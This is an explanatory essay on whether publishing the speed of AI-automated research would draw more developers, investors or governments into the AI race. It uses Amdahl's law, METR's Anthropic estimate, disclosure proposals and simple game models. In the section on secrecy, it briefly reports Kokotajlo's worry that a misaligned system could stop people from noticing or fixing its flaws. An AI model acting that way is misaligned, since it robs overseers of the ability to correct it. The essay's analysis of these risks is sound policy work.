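# Would disclosing faster AI research intensify a race already run at full effort?

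## What AI developers could disclose about the speed of their research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems, such as writing experiment code, monitoring training runs, cleaning data, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. The few companies that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use their own models to automate research in this way, and during 2026 they published increasingly detailed figures on how much they do so. Some researchers and policy groups want them to publish much more, while others worry that the disclosures would make rivals speed up.

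AI research divides roughly into engineering and science. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) classes coding, debugging and monitoring as engineering, and choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and allocating compute as science. (Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run models.) The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. AI helped most with engineering at that time, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests it still does.

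### Research speedup

Research speedup is how much faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. If AI help lets a team do in six months what would have taken twelve, the speedup is two.

Speeding up one task speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose the twelve months consist of six months of coding and six months of other work, such as waiting for experiments to finish and discussing the results. An AI that codes ten times as fast cuts the coding to 0.6 months but doesn't shorten the other work. The project now takes 6.6 months, so the speedup is about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. One researcher at the CSET workshop said that models could take 30 minutes to do some well-chosen tasks that would have taken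 him hours, but the overall speedup could still be modest.

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, and experts disagree about whether that is realistic. Some workshop participants expected AI to take over the slow tasks too, which would make progress compound. Others expected researchers to keep running into new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data, including anything developers disclose, would settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

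Any published speedup is an estimate, because no company can be observed both with and without AI over the same period. The most thorough estimate so far is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell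 to 1.4.

This compares Anthropic with its own past, not with an Anthropic that has no AI, so strictly it is not a research speedup. METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI's contribution is around 1.7, though METR called the judgement substantially uncertain.

### From test scores to recipes

Some disclosures would help a competitor more than others. A benchmark score from an unreleased model that the developer uses internally would help least, because the rival learns only that somebody has reached a certain level, not how. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a disclosure of this kind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Under his proposal, companies would keep a public leaderboard of their best internal results once their models pass agreed scores.

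An estimate of research speedup reveals slightly more, because it bears on the developer's position a year from now as well as its current one. Disclosing the share of research that AI does reveals more still. A company might report how often people review the AI's work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, or how its hiring has changed. Toner and colleagues considered the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI an especially valuable indicator for outsiders. They also warned that the details of how a company builds models into its workflow could matter to its competitive advantage. A rival that learns which jobs agents do well can assign the same jobs to its own agents.

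Developers could go further and give outsiders access to their internal models. Kokotajlo would give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access so that they could look for flaws. But a rival who gained access could use the model for its own work or train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The fullest disclosure would be to publish all algorithms, code and experimental results.

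Whether a disclosure would intensify the race depends on where it falls between revealing pace and revealing methods. Disclosing pace means publishing how capable internal models are, or how much they speed up research, without saying how the developer achieved this. Disclosing methods means publishing techniques, code or model access that others could copy or use. A company already working at full effort cannot work faster because it learns a rival's pace, but it can use a rival's methods. The claim that disclosure changes little among leading developers is therefore plausible mainly for pace.

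In practice the two are hard to separate. Anthropic let METR publish its headline conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thought it was safe for rivals to know the speedup but not the evidence for it. As a result, outsiders must take the number largely on METR's word. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, and backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

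### What is already public

OpenAI has published the most about its own operations. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post "an unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading developer. OpenAI said it published the post because people need to know where the technology is heading if they are to have a say in it. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures on code and experiments suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

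A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, what that costs relative to human labour, how the researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks to do with inference, the running of finished models. Under Amdahl's law, such uneven performance limits the overall speed-up, because the tasks that agents can't do still take as long as before.

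Google has released similar data in the model card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures with projections from benchmark trends for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The projected lengths were 33 times what OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times what Google reports from its own. If Naam is right, disclosing the pace of research can lower expectations as well as raise them.

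Anthropic publishes its estimates in its system cards, which serve the same purpose as model cards. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the report's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it could still have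 left a reader with much too low a number.

Outsiders can also measure some things without a developer's help. METR tests public models for their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models did less well on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the time horizon analysis with more allowance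 for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. These measurements cover only public models, and developers hold newer ones internally.

### Who wants more

The most detailed request comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It published its proposals in August 2026, a month after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. IFP's first recommendation is that companies voluntarily publish five categories of information:

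- general measures of AI capability and the science behind them
- capabilities that matter for AI research in particular
- each company's own automation of research
- its risk management and incidents
- the documents that specify how its models should behave

The second recommendation is that Congress legislate only on risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the behaviour documents. IFP explicitly does not want a legal mandate for the rest, which includes nearly all the information on the pace of research.

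IFP's list covers research methods as well as pace. Alongside internal benchmark scores, IFP asks for scaling laws for reinforcement learning (how much capability a given amount of that training adds), the best split of compute between stages of training, and what data companies train on. A rival could use any of these. IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risk manageable, partly because it believes that most or all of the top companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-wide technical measures. For facts about a single company, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, which implies that competitors might learn something. It would withhold some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs.

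Toner and colleagues were more tentative. Participants in the CSET workshop generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory and how much to tell the public. One option was to give detailed reports to government and general ones to everybody else. Some participants with government experience feared that strict legal duties would stop companies from sharing information informally, as they do now, because lawyers would start vetting it. Voluntary publication also has problems, because companies lack reasons to collect much of the data, treat some of it as secret and may choose what to publish to look good to investors.

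Existing law requires little disclosure about the speed of AI research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but they require nothing specific to automated research. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would go somewhat further. The FRONTIER Act would have developers report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research.

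The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, wants much broader disclosure. Its AI 2040 plan describes a deal between the United States and China under which the public could see nearly all AI research, including code and algorithms, almost as it happens. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and much of the training data would stay secret. The group calls this "total research transparency" and guesses, very roughly, that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. It also expects less racing, because a company gains no lead from a better algorithm that everyone else sees at once. But the deal would also limit how fast companies could advance. A company that published everything on its own today would give away its lead without getting any restraint from others in return.

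### Racing and the case against disclosure

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less caution, because of what a developer's rivals are doing or what it expects them to do. A company can race by buying more chips or moving staff from products to research, which speeds up its work, or by shortening safety tests or letting agents work with less human review, which reduces caution. A company that can't go any faster may still be able to become much less cautious.

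One worry about disclosure is that if a developer announces, say, a doubling of its research speed, its rivals will conclude that they must spend more and check less or fall behind for good. Kokotajlo once shared this worry but came to accept the objection that leading developers already race about as hard as they can. Compute and talent are binding constraints on them, meaning that they can't do more even though they want to, and news of a rival's progress supplies neither. The usual reply is that this is true of the leading developers, but that some governments, investors and smaller developers (companies that train general-purpose models but trail the leaders in capability or compute) have money or chips they have not yet committed. The news could prompt entry by actors still outside the race, meaning that they decide to join it or to pay for someone else to.

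## The case that leading developers cannot race much harder

Kokotajlo once believed that rivals would accelerate if a developer announced milestones toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. But in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he published in April 2025 after a year in draft, he expected rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He thought that secrecy wasn't preventing a race and that only international coordination would bring a serious slowdown.

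The essay is mainly about the dangers of secrecy. It gives no figures on chips or hiring to support the sentence about racing, and it leaves part of the argument unstated. Kokotajlo also wrote that he was not confident in his conclusions. How strong the argument needs to be depends on what he hoped to gain from disclosure.

### What Kokotajlo wanted to disclose, and why

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer, even while they used the system to automate their research. They would fear a public backlash, being shut down, and competitors racing harder to catch up. Kokotajlo had given up that last worry. If he is right about the competitors, those leaders would be keeping quiet partly for a mistaken reason.

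Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the newest models were aligned, meaning they really had the goals their developers intended. Company leaders and some White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this very dangerous, because some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once AI is broadly more capable than people and has wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic. If the models were aligned, the same small group could use them to take power.

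He wanted a public leaderboard of internal results, access for ten thousand outside researchers, and a public promise from chief executives not to train AGI in secret. Each company would publish a safety case explaining why it believes its models don't endanger the public, keep it up to date, and invite comments. Employees could criticise it in public without clearing their posts with the company first.

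He estimated that all this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a more representative range of people, and the rest of society would be more likely to notice a grab for power. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought people tended to exaggerate this downside and that company leaders and officials would be especially prone to.

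Kokotajlo expects such large benefits from publication that he could still favour it if it made rivals slightly faster, so his argument doesn't depend on their being at their limit. Someone who expects little from outside scrutiny needs a stronger version of the claim that rivals cannot race much harder, since even a slight acceleration might then outweigh the gain. The claim also supports publishing the leaderboard more strongly than giving access to models, which could help even a rival at full effort.

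### From scarce resources to unchanged speed

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leading developers already want more compute and more researchers than they can get.
2. News of a rival's progress raises how much they want, but not how much they can get.
3. The speed of their research depends on how much they get.
4. So news of a rival's progress does not change their speed.

Suppose a company has already ordered every chip its suppliers will sell it. Its executives are alarmed to read that a competitor's research has doubled in speed, and they try to order more, but the suppliers still have none to sell.

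A leading developer might outbid another for chips the other was about to receive. The first would speed up and the second would slow down, so the leading developers as a group would move about as fast as before. But if the chips came from outside this group, such as from a bank or a film studio, total spending on AI research would go up.

The argument also applies to reassuring news. If the executives read that the competitor's automation is going badly, they may want fewer chips than before, but they will carry on at the same speed as long as they still want more than they can get. Naam's finding that developers' own figures fall far short of benchmark projections would then not slow the leaders. Anyone who uses this argument to defend disclosure cannot also expect disclosure to calm these companies.

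### A spending limit in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to buy $60 billion of compute next year but can get only $40 billion. A rival then publishes its research speedup, and the developer decides it needs $80 billion. It can still get only $40 billion, so its research goes no faster.

Now suppose $70 billion of compute is available. Before the disclosure, the developer buys the $60 billion it wants. Afterwards, it wants $80 billion but can buy only $70 billion, so the disclosure has raised its spending by $10 billion.

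In general, a developer that wants to spend *w* and can get *a* spends the smaller of the two, min(*w*, *a*). If disclosure raises the amount it wants to spend from *w* to *w′*, its spending rises by min(*w′*, *a*) − min(*w*, *a*), which is zero if *w* was already at least *a*.

Research speed would rise by a smaller proportion than spending. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the compute would make AI research about three times as fast. If the same relation holds for small changes, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Raising spending by 17%, from $60 billion to $70 billion, would then make research about 8% faster, so a year's work would finish nearly four weeks early. The calculation rests on a guess and assumes that research gets the same share of compute as before, but it suggests that a developer able to spend a little more would speed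 up only modestly.

The objection therefore holds only if the limit binds before the disclosure, as it does at $40 billion but not at $70 billion. A developer can also be at its limit for one resource but not another. If it has all the chips it can get but can still hire, the news could lead it to hire more people.

The effect also depends on whether the extra demand raises the limit. Suppose the developer that can get only $40 billion is short of money. Its investors might read the rival's announcement, fear for their existing stake and put in another $10 billion. Spending would rise to $50 billion, even though the developer was already at its limit. If the shortage is of chips, extra demand does less at first because new factories take years to build, but higher orders now may still mean more chips later.

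The argument also assumes that speed is the only thing that can change. A developer with a fixed $40 billion can race harder without spending more by moving chips from safety testing to training, or by testing a model for two weeks instead of six. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a post on a discussion forum, distinguishes between making powerful AI arrive sooner and making the race worse. It treats the second as the more likely effect of Anthropic's racing, which might draw more companies and countries into a more adversarial race. It suggests that Anthropic's racing shortens timelines "at least a little", though not that much, mainly by pressuring OpenAI to release products with less care. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, and may overlook them if a competitor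 is about to launch first. This is the post's judgement, and it doesn't document a particular rushed release, but a developer with limited compute could still release products with less care.

### Rivals who find out anyway

Kokotajlo also expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out what was happening whether or not the American public did. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He argued that publishing safety cases and internal capabilities would mostly tell China's government things it already knew from spying and hacking, or things that would not help it go faster.

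The two arguments are independent. One is that rivals at full effort cannot act on the news, and the other is that rivals who already know it have already acted. The developer in the earlier example, which can get $70 billion of compute, had room to spend more before it learned of its rival's speedup, so the argument from full effort fails in its case. But if it heard about the speedup months before publication from a former employee of the rival, it already wants $80 billion and spends the $70 billion it can get, so publication adds nothing. Publication can speed up a rival only if the rival has room to go faster and learns something from it.

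The argument from spying covers fewer cases than this may suggest. Kokotajlo made it about a foreign government with intelligence agencies. As a commenter on the essay objected, American companies may well know less about one another. Disclosure could also make companies surer of what they had already heard. A board that would not spend another $10 billion on a rumour that a rival's research had sped up might do so once the rival had published the figure and an outside evaluator had confirmed it.

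If Kokotajlo is right about spying, secrecy mostly keeps information from people who have no spies, such as legislators, academic researchers and the public, the people he wanted to inform. Secrecy may also keep information from investors and governments that could join the race, and his argument about China's government doesn't cover them.

### An earlier version, from 2023

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in 2023, in a dispute over whether people worried about AI should help to build it. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommended four approaches, including a successful but careful AI company that would stay competitive while taking alignment more seriously than its peers. He argued that such a company need not speed up the race by much if it never released anything more advanced than others already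 had. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A critic replied that a company close behind the leader puts pressure on it to move faster and release less carefully. Karnofsky agreed, but he expected the effect to be small in a field with many players, where the leader would feel plenty of pressure regardless of what any one of them did. The critic disputed that the field had many players, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had no equals among companies with products on the market and that Google had not been a serious competitor for months. The critic guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought AI progress forward by three to five months. Most of the estimate came from the critic's belief that OpenAI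 had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product a few months earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He argued that research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. Existing AI companies, in his view, had enough money to work at close to top speed for the few months until GPT-4, which would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. The critic thought an early release would bring transformative AI forward by more than those few months, because it attracts money, talent and chip orders sooner, and better AI then helps build the next AI.

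Karnofsky's remark about top speed anticipates Kokotajlo's claim that the leader cannot go any faster. But Karnofsky mainly argued that an eleventh company adds little when ten are already pressing the leader, which can be true even if the leader could go much faster. If Kokotajlo is right, news of a rival would be unimportant even if there were only one.

The critic's figure of three to five months was an admittedly vague guess, and nobody can check what would have happened without Anthropic in 2022. It also concerns the effect of a company and its products, which is much bigger than that of a published statistic. Karnofsky's change of view is more useful here. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 he worried less, because ChatGPT had already drawn attention to the field and one more push would add less. By that reasoning, the worry about disclosure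 weakens as developers use up their room to expand, and a disclosure that would have mattered in 2022 might do little now. The critic also gave a general warning, which applies to Kokotajlo too, that people who argue others would have done the same thing anyway tend to be too sure of it. They leave out indirect effects, such as a new competitor showing investors that competition is possible.

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In it, he gave a reason why companies would race at full effort whatever their rivals did. He said too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so he rejected the common picture in which every company would like to slow down but feels forced to keep up. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, the others would be delighted. Even if everyone who shared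 his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would "snap up" the investment and much of the talent.

If companies would immediately absorb a competitor's money and staff, they presumably want more than they have, as the first premise requires. But this is Karnofsky's forecast about other companies. He is an Anthropic employee with a large financial stake in the company, and the forecast supports Anthropic's decision to stay in the race. In the same interview, he suggested that a responsible company can press its competitors to improve their safety practices, partly by winning recruits who care about safety. If he is right, competitors affect how careful a company is, even if they have little effect on its speed.

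### Developers that hold back

Racing at full effort is partly a choice, and companies can change their minds. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until the summer of 2026, the companies basically said they would race as fast as possible. He was encouraged when OpenAI and Anthropic then responded favourably to the employees who had asked the government to prepare for pacing. A company that held back would be like the developer that spends $60 billion when it could spend $70 billion. It would have room to speed up, and might do so if it learned of a rival's progress. The objection that developers cannot race much harder therefore gets weaker if pacing succeeds.

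The same goes for countries. Kokotajlo described a policy in which the United States would slow down by a few months for safety but stay ahead of China. He put the US lead at about six months, and its size would determine how far the country could slow down. If a Chinese developer published results showing that the lead was actually three months, the United States would have to go faster than it had planned, and a shortage of chips would not prevent it from doing so.

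By this time Kokotajlo no longer expected disclosure alone to achieve much. A transparency law would matter, he said, but "we're still in a race". He now runs the AI Futures Project and recommends its AI 2040 deal between the United States and China. The agreement would restrain the race, and open research would let each country check that the other is keeping to the agreed limits. He accepts that publishing the core algorithms would help other companies catch up, and wants them to, because he doesn't want one country to have a monopoly.

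If the agreement broke down, AI research could speed up a great deal. Kokotajlo imagines that the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began. He roughly guesses that research could then go three to ten times as fast as it would have on the original chips. Each country would have reason to fear that the other had already started speeding up, so he wants the new data centres to have kill switches that either government could use.

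## The case that disclosure draws in actors not yet racing

Even if the leading developers are at their limit, disclosure could intensify the race by bringing in governments, investors and smaller developers. If these groups are holding back because they doubt the money would be well spent, a credible report that AI has doubled the speed of AI research might remove that doubt.

Soon after ChatGPT came out, a commenter on the forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* made a similar complaint, blaming ChatGPT for attracting billions of dollars into AI research from people who would otherwise never have looked into it. The commenter added that a Peking University professor, Zhu Song-Chun, had just told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China must go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. But a published figure for research speedup is a much weaker demonstration than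 ChatGPT, which anyone could try.

### What outsiders would gain from disclosure

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought that Kokotajlo's proposals would greatly speed up other American companies and open-source models. The commenter said disclosure could point competitors in the right research direction, help them secure very large investments, or let them distil the leader's model.

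Of these, only the investment effect could result from disclosing pace alone. An investor who reads that a developer's research has doubled in speed learns that automating research can work, and may fund another company to try it. Distillation requires a model to query, so a benchmark score isn't enough. Good research directions come mainly from disclosed methods, although detailed figures on automation also give some hints. The sceptic objected to Kokotajlo's whole package, so the objection is weaker against a leaderboard alone.

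The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives, but he was more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals.

A supporter of Kokotajlo's proposals replied that distillation was far-fetched, because ten thousand monitored researchers would get only a limited amount of text from the models. The sceptic, who had also worried about other kinds of misuse, agreed that monitoring could work well if each researcher's allowance was small and people audited about 0.1% of the transcripts. Distillation is already a concern for models sold to the public. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had called that summer for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation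 operations". A distiller with access to internal models could learn from a newer model, but would have far less text to train on than a commercial customer can buy.

The sceptic also mentioned that sharing methods could instead slow the field down, because developers have less reason to spend money on discovering algorithmic secrets if those secrets leak quickly. The sceptic didn't know how far to trust this sort of reasoning, and it doesn't obviously apply to disclosing the pace of research.

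### Who would be learning something new

The supporter doubted that disclosure would tell investors much, since they and people in the industry probably know roughly what is happening already. But the supporter thought the wider public could dismiss the same reports as hype until a more credible source confirmed them. An outside evaluator such as METR has less reason than a company to exaggerate how good the company's AI is, so its estimate can persuade people who would ignore the company's own.

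This reply was meant to defend disclosure, since a legislator who thinks the reports are hype has no reason to regulate. But the same legislator, once convinced, might decide that the country needs its own AI programme. A developer that publishes a convincing figure can't choose which conclusion people draw.

But if the supporter is right about who already knows, the two responses aren't equally likely. Disclosure would mostly convince voters, journalists and academics, who can press for restrictions but can't pay for a training run. The people best placed to fund a competitor would have heard the news already. The sceptic put the chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety at only 2% to 20%, and agreed that more transparency would probably increase that spending.

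But investors differ in how much they already know. A venture capitalist who knows OpenAI's researchers may learn nothing from a published speedup, while the managers of a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund may learn a lot, and they control far more money. Governments are an even harder case, because they can both restrict AI and fund it. The supporter's point shows that disclosure has little effect on well-informed insiders, but it doesn't rule out entry by rich outsiders who have so far been unconvinced.

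The supporter also asked whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic competitors were further behind. If a company with a comfortable lead would use the extra time for safety, then helping others catch up is a serious drawback. If it would carry on at full speed anyway, the drawback is small, and the benefit of informing the public could easily outweigh it.

### A worked example of entry

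Suppose, for illustration, that joining the race costs $10 billion and winning it is worth $100 billion. An outsider that puts its chance of winning at 5% expects a return of $5 billion, so it stays out. Then a leading developer publishes its research speedup, and the outsider raises its estimate to 15%. Its expected return is now $15 billion, so it joins.

If three leading developers were each spending $40 billion, total spending rises from $120 billion to $130 billion, or by about 8%, although none of the three changed its own plans. (This assumes that the newcomer doesn't outbid them for chips.)

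An outsider joins the race when its estimated chance of winning exceeds the cost divided by the prize, which is 10% here. Disclosure therefore changes an outsider's decision only if it moves that estimate across the 10% threshold. A company that already put its chance at 12% has joined, and one whose estimate triples from 0.1% to 0.3% still stays out. The number of new entrants depends on how many funds, companies and governments have $10 billion to spend and put their chances just below 10%.

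Bad news wouldn't slow a leading developer that is short of chips, but it might well deter an outsider who was about to join the race. If developers' own figures are as far below benchmark projections as Naam found, publishing them could discourage outsiders from entering.

### Why a rival's lead might keep outsiders away

The weak step in the example is the rise from 5% to 15%. News that a leading developer has doubled its research speed is evidence that automated research works, but also that the leader is getting further ahead. An outsider might therefore conclude that the prize is real but that someone else will win it.

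To separate these effects, let the outsider's overall chance of winning be *q* × *r*, where *q* is the chance that the technology works well enough to produce the prize and *r* is the outsider's chance of winning if it does. Suppose *q* is 25% and *r* is 20% before disclosure, which gives the original 5%. If disclosure raises *q* to 75% and leaves *r* alone, the overall chance is 15% and the outsider joins. But if the outsider also realises how far behind it would start and lowers its estimate of *r* to 8%, the overall chance is only 6%. It then expects to get back $6 billion for its $10 billion, so it stays out. With *q* at 75%, entry pays only if *r* is above about 13%.

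Disclosing the pace of research raises *q* and may lower *r*. Disclosing methods raises *r*, because an outsider that can copy the leader's techniques has a better chance of catching up. Publishing both is therefore more likely to draw in new actors than publishing pace alone.

How much *r* falls depends partly on whether newcomers can get the same help from AI. If the leader works at double speed, a newcomer that starts two years behind and has no AI help would be three years behind after a year, measured in years of unassisted research. If the newcomer can buy access to models nearly as good as the leader's, the gap would grow much more slowly.

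Economists have studied this discouragement for decades in races to develop and patent new products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI firms deciding whether to slow down, traces the idea to papers from the 1980s by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Harris and Vickers. In those models, firms watch their rivals' progress, and a firm that falls behind may become discouraged. A literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that competition is most intense when firms are close together. It also lists reasons a firm might publish its progress, such as to signal that it is strong and committed to the race, or to make risk-averse competitors give up. A developer could publish an impressive speedup for the same reasons, and an outsider who suspects this may not believe the claim.

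*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a formal model of states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. In the model, public information is on balance less risky than private information, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. That exception may well apply to AI. Kokotajlo thinks that whoever controls the first AGI might be able to use it to take power.

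### Actors who join despite being behind

A leader's head start discourages outsiders most when only the winner earns anything. Suppose that in the example, an outsider that joins and finishes second still earns $10 billion if the technology works, perhaps by selling a cheaper model. Before the disclosure, joining is worth $7 billion on average and the outsider stays out. Afterwards, even though *r* has fallen to 8%, joining is worth $12.9 billion and the outsider joins. It has little hope of beating the leader but is now fairly confident that there will be a large market. An investor who expects AI to support several profitable companies, as cars and mobile phones do, has less reason to worry about the leader's head start.

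A reader replying to the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* pointed out that a sudden jump in AI capability would imply a steep rise in the return on investment, though the reader thought such a jump unlikely. If investors learn from a published speedup that a jump may have begun, they have a strong reason to invest quickly. Much of that money might go to the leading developers, which wouldn't add a competitor but could relieve a shortage of cash. Investors would fund a newcomer if they couldn't buy into the leaders at an acceptable price, or if they believed that a small team of experienced researchers could catch up.

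Smaller developers already have chips and staff, so their main cost of entry is the revenue they give up. A company that uses most of its chips to run cheap models for customers could move them to training a frontier model, one that competes with the best available. If this cost it $4 billion in lost sales, it would need only a 4% chance at the $100 billion prize to break even, and in the example it would have moved the chips even before the disclosure. Smaller developers that are still holding back therefore presumably rate their chances as very poor, or value the prize less. Learning a leader's methods would help such a company more than learning the leader's pace, because it probably already believes that better models are possible.

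*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. The participants were already in a race, so the experiment doesn't show whether outsiders would join one. It does suggest that a smaller developer already committed to the race may respond to a rival's lead by taking more risks.

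### Governments and the fear of losing

A government may care less about the prize than about what happens if another country wins it. Suppose the government in the example would also lose $80 billion if a rival won, and a rival is sure to win if the technology works and the government doesn't win. Winning instead of losing is then worth $180 billion, so the government needs about a 5.6% chance of winning to justify spending $10 billion. It stays out at 5% but starts a programme when the disclosure raises its chance to 6%. A private investor with the same 6% chance would not invest.

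*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how such fears could be self-fulfilling. A country that races may convince its opponent that only racing can prevent a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate everyone else, and the opponent then starts to race too. The paper claims more confidently that racing changes what opponents believe about their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. Its argument is about racing, and a developer that publishes how much its research has sped up isn't necessarily racing any harder. But a foreign official who reads that American AI research has doubled in speed could easily take it as proof that a race is under way.

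Certainty has a similar effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. When both are confident that superintelligence is possible, and don't weigh catastrophe too heavily, the state behind becomes desperate and the state ahead becomes self-confident. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure it could win a sprint. A disclosure that removes this uncertainty could therefore make a pause harder to agree on. The model also supports disclosing evidence of danger, since states that expect greater harm from losing control are more willing to pause.

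Not every government that is behind would respond to a disclosure by taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The result changes when hostility is high. A disclosure by an American company might therefore have little effect on a small ally and a much larger one on China, which has a capable AI industry and reason to fear falling behind.

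A new government programme could also be hard for outsiders to see. In its 2026 statement on open-weights models (whose weights anyone can download), Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security ministry alone. If disclosure prompted a programme like that, there would be another competitor, and the public would know less about the race as a whole.

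Secrecy can make restraint harder as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Disclosing the pace of research would shorten the delay. A company or government that wants a slowdown might accept some new entrants to the race in return, particularly if they could be brought into the agreement.

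### A survey of safety specialists in 2023

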